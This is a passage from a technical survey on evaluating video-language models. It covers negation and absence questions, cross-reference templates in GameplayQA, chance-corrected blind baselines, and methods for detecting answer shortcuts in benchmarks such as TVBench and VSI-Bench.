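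Reasoning does not reliably help, however. In UCF101-AD, Ovis2.5-9B improved from 34.1 to 40.4 percent on negative clips when it reasoned first, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored 20.9 percent, below the ordinary version's 29.6. Abdullah and colleagues report that reasoning often led the models to choose the most plausible action.

A prompt that tells the model to check the people, objects, setting, physical contact and motion before naming an action worked better. On clips from six other datasets, with the right action replaced by a "none" option, the prompt raised Ovis2.5-9B's score on every set, for example from 51.2 to 74.3 percent on HMDB51. But "none" was the right answer to every question in that test, so a prompt that only made the model more likely to answer "none" would also have raised its scores.

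Models have similar trouble detecting missing sounds. In *DAVE* (2025), a benchmark that combines sound and video, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 59.86 percent on questions about whether the two were synchronised and 8.50 percent on detecting that a sound was absent.

### The word "not"

Absence questions also require a model to understand negation. A model can perceive a clip correctly and still choose "reloads a rifle", an action that does occur in the clip, because it has answered the question without the "NOT".

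Language models often give the same answer after a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions that models had answered correctly. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", models often still answer "Madrid". Across eight models, 37.4 to 71.1 percent of answers stayed the same, with 39.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

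These rates don't carry over directly to absence questions about video. The prompts were open-ended and used text or still images, and they asked questions that people would rarely ask, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. An absence question such as "Which action did the player NOT perform?" is natural, limits the answers to the listed options, and uses capitals to draw attention to the negation.

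Judging by their scores, models seem to have had limited trouble with the word "NOT" in GameplayQA. A model that overlooked it would look for something that happened, find three such options, and almost never choose the right one. GPT-5 scored 86.2 percent, so it could have overlooked the negation in at most about 14 percent of the questions. For the average model, the limit is about 28 percent.

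Research suggests that language models often register negation but give it too little weight. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six families of open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right word in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences without negation but in only 45 to 58 percent of those with it. Yet adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction in at least 95 percent of the pairs of sentences with and without it. Disabling some of the later attention layers, which carry information between words, raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on the negated sentences from 50.5 to 67.8 percent.

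The two studies differ on how models arrive at an alternative. Zhou and colleagues find that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" stands for solids and liquids. Yoon, Lim and colleagues find that models suppress the original answer and promote a default substitute. On either account, a model fails when its support for the original answer is stronger than the effect of the negation.

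Larger models do not always handle negation better. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that the larger versions of some early language models were less sensitive to negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 7,379 negated questions about images, each with two options, and found that performance fell and then rose as models grew.

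#### Negation in tests on video

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) include video in NegBench, the benchmark in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. In its multiple-choice task, a model must match a clip with one of four captions, which may say that something is present, that something is absent, or both. Chance is 25 percent. On video, the original CLIP scored 32.1 percent, and a version trained to be more sensitive to wording scored 27.3 percent. Training on millions of captions with negation raised these scores to 44.9 and 46.2 percent.

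Results on still images show how the mistakes arise. On one set, CLIP scored 82 percent when the correct caption described what was present and 3 percent when it mentioned only what was absent. CLIP gave "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same representation, so a caption containing "no dog" still scored as a good match for an image with a visible dog.

For video, the researchers averaged CLIP's representations of four frames. CLIP can't read a question and reason about it, so its failures are weak evidence about the models in GameplayQA.

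NegBench also tests whether a model can find the right video from a written description. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) reports that an adapted version of Tarsier 2, a video-language model, placed the right video in its top five for 65.1 percent of ordinary descriptions and 65.0 percent of descriptions with negation. The original CLIP scored 50.6 and 45.8 percent.

The gap has almost disappeared, but that need not mean the adapted model understands negation. NegBench makes many of its negated descriptions by adding a statement that something is absent to an ordinary description, as in "A person is cooking but not eating". A model that ignored "but not eating" would still search for a person cooking and do as well as it does with the ordinary description.

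Pairs of questions about the same clip would test negation more directly. For the invented clip, a program could offer the options "reloads a rifle" and "opens a crate" in two questions, one asking which action the player performed and the other asking which action the player did not perform. A model that overlooks the "not" will give the same answer twice and get exactly one question right. A model that processes the negation but confuses the two actions will get both wrong.

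## Cross-reference questions within and across videos

A cross-reference question asks what was happening at a particular moment, so it must identify that moment. Wang and colleagues do this with another label in the same video, a time range, or a label in a second recording of the same match. To show all three, suppose the teammate in the invented clip also made a recording, in which they throw the grenade from 8 to 9 seconds and run for cover from 9 to 11.

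| What fixes the moment | Code | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label in the same video | WO2SA-IDENT | At the moment when the object "a ladder" appeared, which of the following actions did the player perform? | climbs a ladder |
| A time range | TR2SA-IDENT | During [00:09 to 00:10], which of the following actions did the player perform? | climbs a ladder |
| A label in another video | V1-WE2V2-SA-IDENT | At the moment when the event "an explosion" occurred in Video 1, which of the following actions did the player in Video 2 perform at the same time? | runs for cover |

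The code lists the type of label that identifies the moment, the type of label that supplies the answer, and the question form, in that order. WO stands for an object in the world, WE for an event, SA for the player's own action and TR for a time range, and the "2" means "to". WO2SA-IDENT is therefore an identification question in which an object identifies the moment and the player's action is the answer. Codes for existence questions also include the kind of distractor. For example, TR2OA-EXIST-Temporal is the code for asking whether another player looted a fallen guard in the first four seconds.

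There are six types of label. Within one video, the reference and the answer must be of different types, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. Across two videos, they can also be of the same type, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, because it makes sense to ask what one player did while another was reloading. Wang and colleagues use the 30 pairs for identification, existence and absence questions, and the 36 for identification and existence questions only.

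Reversing a pair can change how many correct answers a question has. "When the player reloaded a rifle, which of the following best describes their state?" has one labelled answer in the invented clip, "health is low". The reverse question, about what the player did while their health was low, has three, because the player crouched, reloaded and started up the ladder during those eight seconds. That leaves none of the player's real actions to use as a temporal distractor. Short references generally make more precise questions than long ones because they overlap with fewer labels.

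### When two labels count as simultaneous

The answer to a cross-reference question is a label that overlaps the reference in time. If one label runs from *s*₁ to *e*₁ and another from *s*₂ to *e*₂, the time they share is:

```
overlap = min(e₁, e₂) − max(s₁, s₂)
```

The ladder is visible from 6 to 12 seconds and the climb lasts from 7 to 11, so they overlap for four seconds. The reload ends at 5 seconds, one second before the ladder appears, so its overlap with the ladder is −1.

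The template's wording doesn't quite match this rule. "At the moment when the object appeared" suggests the sixth second, when the ladder comes into view, but the player isn't performing any labeled action then. The climb is the right answer only if "appeared" means "was visible".

Very short overlaps cause more trouble. Suppose a second annotator notices the edge of the ladder at 4.8 seconds and starts the label there. The ladder now overlaps the reload by a fifth of a second. "Reloads a rifle" becomes a second right answer to the ladder question, and the answer to "When the ladder appeared, did the player reload a rifle?" changes from no to yes. A model that receives one frame per second has only about a one-in-five chance of getting a frame from that overlap, so its input may not show why the answer is yes.

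Wang and colleagues don't specify a minimum overlap. A builder could set a margin of, say, half a second. A label would count as right only if it overlaps the reference by at least that much, and as wrong only if a gap of at least that much separates them. The program would discard labels that fall in between. The original ladder question passes this test, but the version whose label starts at 4.8 seconds fails.

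For AGQA, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the labels instead. In their source annotations, "taking a pillow from somewhere" often ended after "holding a pillow" had begun, so they adjusted the times to make the taking end before the holding began. This is sensible for questions about the order of events but would be risky for cross-reference questions, because it can remove overlaps that happened in the video.

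### Reading a wrong answer

Suppose the ladder question has these options:

| Option | Kind | What choosing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| climbs a ladder | right answer | the model found the moment and recognised the action |
| reloads a rifle | temporal distractor | it recognised a real action but placed it at the wrong time |
| throws a grenade | role distractor | it looked at the right time but credited the wrong person |
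| opens a crate | scene distractor | it saw something that never happened, or guessed |

These are only possible explanations. A model that ignores the time could also choose the grenade, because it appears in the clip. A model that takes "appeared" to mean the sixth second might choose the reload because it was the last thing the player had done. Random guessing would select each wrong option a quarter of the time. The pattern becomes informative over many questions, for example if each question has one distractor of each kind and well over a third of a model's errors fall on the temporal ones.

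The word "ladder" also appears in both the ladder question and its right answer, so a model could pick "climbs a ladder" without the video. AGQA's generator deletes the most blatant questions of this sort, such as "What did they hold while holding a blanket?" Using the explosion as the reference would remove the hint, but it would also change what the distractors test. The grenade throw ends just as the explosion begins, so "throws a grenade" would be wrong about both the time and the person, and choosing it would no longer show which mistake the model had made.

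Wang and colleagues' own ladder question, from a *Minecraft* video, avoids the repeated word. When a ladder appears, the player is interacting with a villager. The wrong options are attacking a villager, looking for loot in a stone tower, and chopping wood, which the player does at another time.

### Two abilities in one score

Answering a cross-reference question by watching takes two abilities: finding the moment and recognising what happens then. Let *f* be the probability that a model finds the moment, *r* the probability that it answers correctly once it has, and *g* the probability that it answers correctly when it hasn't. Then:

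```
accuracy = f × r + (1 − f) × g
```

If *f* is 0.6, *r* is 0.9 and the model otherwise guesses evenly among four options, so that *g* is 0.25, its accuracy is 64 percent. But a model that uses the wrong moment may not guess evenly. If it detects a reload in the second to fifth seconds, and "reloads a rifle" is an option, it will probably choose that. If temporal distractors lower *g* to 0.10, accuracy falls to 58 percent, even though *f* and *r* are unchanged.

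The score also doesn't show which ability is weak. With *g* at 0.25, the model above, which is weak at finding the right moment, gets 64 percent. A model that is weak at recognition, finding the moment 90 percent of the time but then answering correctly only 68 percent of the time, would score about the same.

A paired identification question can tell them apart. A researcher cuts out the six seconds in which the ladder is visible, keeps the same four options, and asks which action the player performed. The model no longer has to find the moment, so its accuracy on such questions estimates *r*. The formula then gives *f*:

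```
f = (accuracy − g) / (r − g)
```

Asking about the whole clip wouldn't work, because the player also reloaded during it. The estimate still depends on an assumption about *g*. If *r* is 0.9 and accuracy is 64 percent, *f* is 0.60 when *g* is 0.25 and about 0.68 when *g* is 0.10. Cutting can also make recognition easier, because a model limited to 32 frames samples a short extract more densely than the full video. That would make the estimate of *r* too high and the estimate of *f* too low.

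#### Prerequisite tests in ViLMA

Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues (2023) built paired tests of this kind into a benchmark, *ViLMA*. They tested older video-language models that score how well a sentence matches a video. A model passes an item if it scores the true sentence higher than a false one. Each main item has a simpler prerequisite, which they call a proficiency test. If the main item tests whether the model can tell folding a piece of paper from unfolding it, the prerequisite tests whether the model recognises the paper. For items about how often an action occurs, the prerequisite tests whether the model recognises the action.

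Kesen and colleagues then count a main answer as correct only if the model also passed the prerequisite. The table gives three of their results.

| Model and test | Prerequisite | Main test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip, changes of state | 94.8% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| VindLU, rare actions | 94.2% | 93.1% | 88.0% |
| OPT (no video), spatial relations | 59.0% | 84.7% | 55.7% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

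The pairing shows that CLIP4Clip had trouble with the change rather than the object. The model nearly always recognised the object, but when it did, it answered the main question correctly about 55 percent of the time (52.1 divided by 94.8), barely better than guessing.

Kesen and colleagues take the drop from the main score to the combined score as a sign that many right answers were accidental. The drop alone is weak evidence for that, because the combined score falls whenever a model gets a main item right but fails its prerequisite. Even random guessing gives a main score of 50 percent and a combined score of 25 percent. The model's accuracy on main items whose prerequisite it passed is easier to interpret.

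OPT, a language model that never saw the videos, beat all twelve video-language models on spatial relations, except in the prerequisites. Its score fell 29 points when it also had to get the prerequisite right, but it still finished ahead of the best video-language model, which scored 44.2 percent. Pairing each question with a prerequisite reduces the credit for lucky or text-based answers, but a model can still reject a false sentence without seeing the video if the sentence sounds implausible.

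The ladder question would need two prerequisites, one asking whether a ladder appeared at all and the other asking the identification question on the cut clip. A model that passed both but failed the full question would probably have trouble working out how the two things relate in time.

### GameplayQA's results

Wang and colleagues do not pair their cross-reference questions in this way, so their scores combine the two abilities.

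| What fixes the moment | Average of 16 models | Best model | Humans | Questions | Average length of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label in the same video | 62.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.5% | 84.2% | 423 | 23.0 s |
| A time range | 66.8% | Gemini 3 Flash, 80.2% | 100.0% | 81 | 24.3 s |
| A label in another video | 59.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 81.0% | 88.9% | 207 | 94.7 s |

Video length may partly explain why the averages make linking events across recordings look like the hardest of the three. The videos in those questions are about four times as long, and longer videos generally bring more errors. The 94.7 seconds is probably the combined length of several recordings, since the benchmark's 100 videos average only about 22 seconds each. A fairer comparison would give a model all the recordings but ask about only one, to keep the amount of footage the same.

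Contrary to the overall average, the strongest models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and the three Gemini models) do better on questions across recordings, averaging 74.8 percent, than on questions that use a label within one video, where they average 69.9 percent. The other eleven average 53.0 and 59.1 percent. So either the extra footage is not a great obstacle for some models, or something else about the questions offsets the difficulty.

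One possibility is that the question forms differ. The questions across recordings include no absence questions, and they may include more yes/no questions, which are easier to guess. Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest models overall, scores 58.5 percent on the questions across recordings, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B scores 46.4 percent. This gap would be odd if the questions mainly measured perception, but less odd if a model's tendency to say yes or no affects many of its answers.

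A model may also be able to answer some of these questions without working out how the two recordings line up. If the same explosion is visible in both, the model can find it in Video 2 and see what that player is doing. A question that refers to a reload visible in only one recording would be a better test of synchronisation.

#### Do time ranges test a sense of time?

A question about "[00:09 to 00:10]" seems to require knowing when each frame occurs. Only the three Gemini models received the whole video file, while the other thirteen received frames without timestamps. If this knowledge were essential, the Gemini models should have a much larger lead on questions that use time ranges than on questions that use labels.

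| Question | Three Gemini models | Other thirteen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say when something happened | 63.3% | 37.9% | 25.4 points |
| Say what happened in a time range | 75.7% | 64.8% | 10.9 points |
| Say what happened alongside another label | 70.1% | 60.7% | 9.3 points |

Their lead is very large when the answer is a time, but when the question contains a time range, it is hardly larger than when the question contains a label. Models given separate frames may be able to work out the time in short videos by counting the frames. Some ranges may also be wide enough to need little precision. The example Wang and colleagues give with their templates, [00:01 to 00:12], covers eleven seconds, about half of an average video. Or the distractors may be easy to rule out regardless of the time. The higher average for time ranges is therefore not good evidence that models can track time.

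In Wang and colleagues' small test on dashcam and Lego videos, the average scores followed the same order as the main averages. The four models averaged 77.5 percent on questions with time ranges, 64.5 percent with labels in the same video and 62.5 percent with labels across videos. These scores are consistent with only 10, 50 and 30 questions, respectively, so the order could easily change with a different sample.

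### Indirect references in AGQA

AGQA also used indirect references, which require a model to identify one thing before it can answer a question about another. Its program could turn "Did the person twist the bottle?" into "Did the person twist the object they were holding last?" The answer stays the same, but the model now has to work out that the object is the bottle.

Because each such question has a direct counterpart, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could measure what the indirect wording cost. They took the direct questions that a model had answered correctly and checked how often it also got the indirect version right. These are the results for HCRN, one of the three models they trained and tested in 2021:

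| Indirect reference to | Example | Indirect version also right |
|---|---|---|
| An object | the object they threw | 81.0% |
| An action | the longest action | 80.2% |
| A time | before holding the dish | 83.9% |
| A relationship | the thing they did to the laptop | 46.8% |

HCRN thus lost 16 to 20 percent of its right answers with the first three kinds of reference and more than half with the fourth. Another model, HME, had similar losses, and PSAC lost about a third of its right answers even with the easier kinds.

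The loss on relationships reflects the questions as much as the models. When Grunde-McLaughlin revised the benchmark as AGQA 2.0, she removed references such as "the thing they were doing to" an object, because it was often unclear what they referred to. She also removed phrases such as "the object they held before running", because a question with several time phrases could be hard to parse.

The higher figures also do not prove that models resolved the references. HCRN scored 47.42 percent on AGQA with the videos and 47.00 percent when trained and tested without them. A model that relies on which answers are common can give the same answer to both versions of a question without finding the bottle in either. Indirect references can also provide clues to the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin suspected that they caused leftover biases in questions about the order of events, and balanced the answers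 separately for each kind of reference.

### Reading order from frames or from position numbers

Two models that find moments equally well may do it by different means. Rahman showed this in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (July 2026) for two families of open models, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. Both gained about 20 points on TempCompass, a benchmark of short videos, when they received the full video instead of a single frame, so by that measure they were equally good at using temporal information.

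A model can get the order of frames from at least two sources. One is the sequence in which the frames arrive. The other is a position number attached to each frame's vectors, which the model uses when it combines information from different parts of its input. The two normally match, but Rahman reversed the frames while keeping each frame's original number. If a background changes from pink to blue, the reversed frames show it going from blue to pink, but the pink frames still have the lower numbers. Qwen3-VL answered "blue to pink", matching the arrival order, and Molmo2 answered "pink to blue", matching the position numbers.

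The table shows results on 232 four-option questions from a second benchmark, TVBench, about the direction in which something moves. In the first column of figures, the position numbers matched the reversed frames, so the model's input was simply a video playing backwards.

| Model | Numbers match: follows the frames | Numbers conflict: follows the frames | Numbers conflict: follows the numbers |
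|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Molmo2 could describe a backwards video correctly when the numbers matched. Changing only the numbers made it report the original direction, which it had never been shown. Qwen3-VL mostly kept describing the video as shown.

This experiment is informative because Rahman scored answers against both directions. If Rahman had counted only how often Qwen3-VL gave the original answer, its low score could have meant that the conflict had confused the model. Shuffling the frames, a more common test, shows that a model uses order but not where it gets the order from.

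The difference may come partly from how the models combine frames. In Qwen3-VL, each frame can draw only on earlier ones, so the processing itself provides information about their order. In Molmo2, frames can draw on both earlier and later ones, so the model has to rely mainly on position numbers to tell their order. But PerceptionLM, a third family, processes frames in sequence like Qwen3-VL and has simple position numbers like Molmo2, and its behaviour falls between the two. The families were also trained differently, so Rahman does not attribute the result to any one feature.

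The evidence is stronger for Molmo2 than for Qwen3-VL. On TempCompass questions that a model could answer from the full video but not from one frame, Molmo2 4B and 8B almost always followed the numbers. The larger Qwen3-VL tended to follow the frames, while the smaller one showed no clear preference. All seven models tested had fewer than ten billion parameters. The method requires changing a model's internal inputs, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT or Gemini models.

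Reversed videos also pose a separate problem because models are biased towards answers in which events run forwards. When a construction video was played in reverse, so that a building appeared to be demolished, models tended to answer that it was being constructed. In six of the seven models, 59 to 75 percent of the errors on reversed videos were the forward answer, compared with about 37 percent expected from random errors. Both main families had this bias to a similar degree, so it can't explain why they responded differently to the conflict.

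Rahman tested single videos, and the two signals could matter differently with several. GameplayQA's prompt lists all the frames of Video 1 before those of Video 2, so an explosion near the end of Video 1 comes before everything in Video 2, both in the sequence and in ordinary position numbers, even though the recordings run at the same time. A model has to match moments by their place within each recording, and neither signal directly provides that match.

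Time-range questions could extend Rahman's method to templated benchmarks. In the invented clip, the player's health is low from 0 to 8 seconds. If the frames run backwards, the first three seconds show the end of the original clip, when health is no longer labeled low. Asked whether health was low from 0 to 3 seconds, a model that follows the frames should answer no, and one that follows the original timestamps should answer yes. The ladder question would not distinguish the two models, because the ladder and the climb overlap whichever way the clip runs.

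## Answering correctly without watching the video

A model can answer a templated question correctly without finding the right moment, recognising the action or even using the clip. The question and its options may reveal the answer, and sometimes a single frame does. The table separates four sources of such correct answers, using questions about a clip like the invented one.

| Source | Question and options | What gives the answer away |
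|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | When the player was performing the action "reloads a rifle", which of these best describes their state? holding a rifle; swimming; driving a truck; unconscious | People hold a rifle to reload it |
| Answer statistics | How many times did the player perform the action "reloads a rifle"? 1; 4; 7; 9 | In short clips, small counts are right far more often than large ones |
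| Cues in the options | Which of these actions did the player perform? opens a crate; throws a grenade; reloads a pistol; crouches behind a low wall to avoid enemy fire | Only the true description has the detail that an annotator added |
| A single frame | Did the player perform the action "climbs a ladder"? yes; no | Any frame with a ladder straight ahead suggests yes |

Whether a correct answer is unearned depends on what the test is meant to measure. One frame is enough to answer "Did the object 'a ladder' appear in the video?" That becomes a problem if people take the score as evidence that the model recognises actions.

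MVBench, where ChatGPT had written many of the questions, had all four sources. In *TVBench*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) found questions about television dramas that a model could answer by knowing the characters' names. In others, only the right option mentioned the subject of the question. In the counting task, "3" was right for 90 of the 200 questions, so always answering "3" would have scored 45 percent. With only the text, GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0 percent, compared with 43.5 percent with the video.

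Across all 20 MVBench tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38.2 percent from the text alone, 48.5 percent from the text and one random frame, and 60.5 percent with the video. Guessing scores 27.3 percent.

Cores and colleagues went back to plain templates for their replacement benchmark, TVBench. They took the options from existing annotations and often listed only things that happened in the clip. In six of the ten tasks, all questions share the same options, and each option is correct equally often. The best text-only model scored just 1.4 points above chance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above chance when given one frame. Tarsier-34B, one of the strongest video models at the time, scored 4.9 points below chance when the videos ran backwards, as one would expect of a model that follows the order of events.

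### Blind tests and the correction for chance

The raw score of a blind test is easy to misread because guessing also earns marks. A better measure is how much of the range between chance and the full score survives without the video:

```
share kept = (blind − chance) / (full − chance)
```

After subtracting the 27.3 percent expected from guessing, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on MVBench without the video is 33 percent of its score with the video, or (38.2 − 27.3) / (60.5 − 27.3). Without that correction, the figure is 63 percent. With a single frame, the corrected figure is 64 percent, so questions that could be answered without seeing motion were a bigger problem than questions whose wording gave away the answer.

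The share kept depends on the model as well as the questions. If a better model scored 80 percent with the video and still 38.2 percent without it, the share would fall to 21 percent although the benchmark hadn't changed. The share also measures what a model can answer without the video, so it may overstate how much the model answers that way when the video is available. For example, a model that could guess that the player is holding a rifle may still use the video to answer.

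Ignoring chance can exaggerate how many questions are answerable without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can answer 40 to 60 percent of the questions in popular video benchmarks from the text alone. On Video-MME, which has four options per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2 percent without the video. If it guessed evenly among the options when it couldn't otherwise answer, it could answer about 44 percent of the questions without guessing and got another 14 percent right by chance.

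Even 44 percent is high, because Video-MME had been filtered to remove questions that a leading model of the time could answer blind, without the video. Such a filter can become less effective as models learn more and reason better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.3 percent blind on the same benchmark. Blind scores don't rise steadily with newer models, though, since GPT-5 scored only 1.2 points more than GPT-4o.

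Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions that GPT-5 mini answered correctly without the video. On two benchmarks of academic subjects, outside knowledge was the most common explanation. Other questions could be answered by elimination. For example, when asked where someone is pouring cooking oil, a model can rule out the sink, the floor and the counter, which leaves the wok. Outside knowledge probably helps less with questions about which player reloaded when, so the greater risk for a templated benchmark is that models exploit its statistical patterns and answer options.

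### Six benchmarks without their videos

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with and without video on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | Full | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 45.5% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32.4% |
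| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30.4% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26.1% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12.2% |

Models' accuracy without the video averages about half of their accuracy with it, but after correcting for guessing, the share they keep averages only 29 percent. The correction matters most for QBench-Video, which tests judgements of picture quality. Accuracy there without the video is 66 percent of accuracy with it, the highest ratio of the six benchmarks, largely because the questions have few options and are easier to guess.

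The model scored about the same with black screens in place of the videos as with no video at all. These scores don't show whether it reasoned from the text or had been trained on the questions, and Piercy and colleagues avoid claiming that it had memorised them.

Five rules that need no model test how much the wording alone reveals about the answer. They pick the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one most like the other options, or the one least like them. The best rule for each benchmark scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. These scores overstate how well the rules would do in practice, because nobody would know in advance which one to use. The blind model still beat the best rule by 10.8 points on average, so most of its advantage over chance came from something subtler than length or repeated words.

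A low blind score can also be an artefact of scoring. On one blind run of QBench-Video, the benchmark's own scorer gave the model 17.3 percent, less than half the chance level. The model had put its letter in parentheses in 562 of 868 answers, a format the scorer didn't accept. The same answers scored 50.8 percent with a more tolerant scorer.

#### The order of the options

Shuffling the options changed no benchmark's score by more than 1.3 points. Older models had strong preferences for certain positions. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues, 2024) gave three video models questions whose options were all identical, so that an unbiased model would choose each position equally often. Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA mostly favoured the second option and neglected the later ones.

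The small effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash doesn't prove that the model ignores position, because average accuracy can miss a position bias. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always chooses the first option scores 25 percent before shuffling and about 25 percent after it, even though its choices depend only on position. Park and colleagues required a right answer in every rotation of the options, which may be why they found that position mattered to current models. Piercy and colleagues also treat their result as descriptive, since only half of their confidence intervals for shuffled and renumbered options fell within the two-point margin they had set.

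#### Taking the options away

If the options reveal so much about the answer, one remedy is to have the model write its own. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower on all six benchmarks when it did this, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the grading. Two other models graded each written answer from 0 to 100, and a score of 80 or above counted as correct. On QBench-Video, accuracy fell from 74.7 percent to 64.2 or 60.3, depending on the judge. On EgoSchema, it fell from 80.6 percent to 22.6 or 30.2.

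Guessing explains little of the EgoSchema drop. When another model matched the written answers to the original options, it picked the right option 73.9 percent of the time, so the answers usually contained enough information to identify it. Matching recovered much less on Video-MME v2, where accuracy was 49.3 percent, compared with 68.2 percent when the tested model chose an option itself. The matching model sometimes found no suitable option, which counted as wrong.

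Piercy and colleagues also tested three agents, systems that search a video in several steps with tools. They showed the agents the answer options only after the search, when it was time to choose. On every benchmark, accuracy was within 3.4 points of what the agents scored when they had the options from the start. The options therefore seem to help mainly with choosing an answer, and much less with deciding where to look.

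### Patterns that a model has to learn

Some regularities in a benchmark can be learned only from its answers, so a blind test with an untrained model misses them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) showed this in *What Gives the Answer Away?* using RoBERTa, a language model that never saw the videos. On TVQA, a set of five-option questions about television shows, RoBERTa scored 30.75 percent with its own weights frozen and 48.91 percent after full training on the text of other TVQA questions. On questions about films, training raised its score from 22.52 to 37.33 percent. Chance was 20 percent in both cases.

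RoBERTa partly learned the habits of individual question writers. When Yang and colleagues tested it on questions by a writer whose work it had not trained on, accuracy usually fell, in two cases by more than 20 points. Templates remove most differences in how people phrase questions, but not in how they phrase labels. Templates also add any regularities that the generator creates.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that builders look for such patterns before releasing a benchmark. Their Test-set Stress-Test works like this:

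1. Remove the videos and keep each question, its options and its right answer.
2. Divide the questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
3. Train a language model on the text and answers of four folds.
4. Have the trained model answer the fifth fold. On multiple-choice questions, its score is the probability it gives the right option. On questions that ask for a number, it gets partial credit for coming close.
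5. Repeat until each fold has served as the fifth, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
6. Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before training.

The last step separates patterns in the test from the model's prior knowledge. Each question's score also shows how easily it can be answered from the text alone. With Qwen2-7B as the language model, the procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for a 5,130-question benchmark.

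| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (video, templates) | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (images, templates) | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| MMStar (images) | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| Video-MME (video) | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU (images) | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains from unrounded scores.)

VSI-Bench asks about indoor scenes, for example how many chairs there are or how large an object is. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". Object sizes are also predictable. The dishwashers in its videos average 90.4 centimetres in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 centimetres. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42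 questions that mention one.

Video-MME has the opposite weakness. Qwen2-7B learned little from training on its text, but GPT-4o answered 46.6 percent of its questions without the video, presumably from knowledge and reasoning. Testing a model blind without first training it on the benchmark's text would reveal this weakness but miss most of the one in VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen2-7B's blind scores on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench were similar, near the 25 percent expected from guessing on MMStar's four options. Training raised them by 5.4 and 13.6 points, respectively.

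The 18-point difference may not all be due to templates. The two templated benchmarks also differ from the others in subject, and much of VSI-Bench's gain comes from questions with numerical answers, where it gained 21.9 points. GameplayQA has only 104 counting questions, so VSI-Bench's 13.6-point gain on multiple choice is a better guide to how exposed GameplayQA is. TVBench's balanced answers remove the simplest patterns, but its near-chance blind scores came from untrained models, so they don't rule out other patterns.

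#### When training teaches the patterns

A model can learn these patterns without access to the test answers, because training data from the same generator contains them too. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates and different scenes, then trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them with the videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 percent with the test videos, and almost as much without them, from 25.9 to 44.7 percent.

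The advantage of having the video grew by only 1.6 points, from 10.8 to 12.4, although someone who saw only the first pair of scores would report a 20.4-point improvement in spatial perception. The 1.6 points may understate visual learning, since a model can learn to see that there are two chairs and also learn that "2" is a good guess. But the 20.4-point gain alone is very weak evidence of visual learning.

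Removing easily guessed questions from training data may improve a model's scores. Zhang and colleagues took a mixed collection of video and image questions and dropped those that GPT-5 mini could answer from the text alone, which left 69.1 percent of the collection. A model trained on the remaining questions scored up to 6.2 points higher than one trained on all of them.

### Pruning, and what to compare it with

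Brown and colleagues also tried removing the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench. For the version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, they wrote separate rules for each type of question, based on answer statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

On the questions that remained, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 percent and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7 percent, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Brown and colleagues had removed the questions that were easiest to guess, so the lower blind score is unsurprising. But when they removed the same proportion at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, so a smaller test alone doesn't explain the widening.

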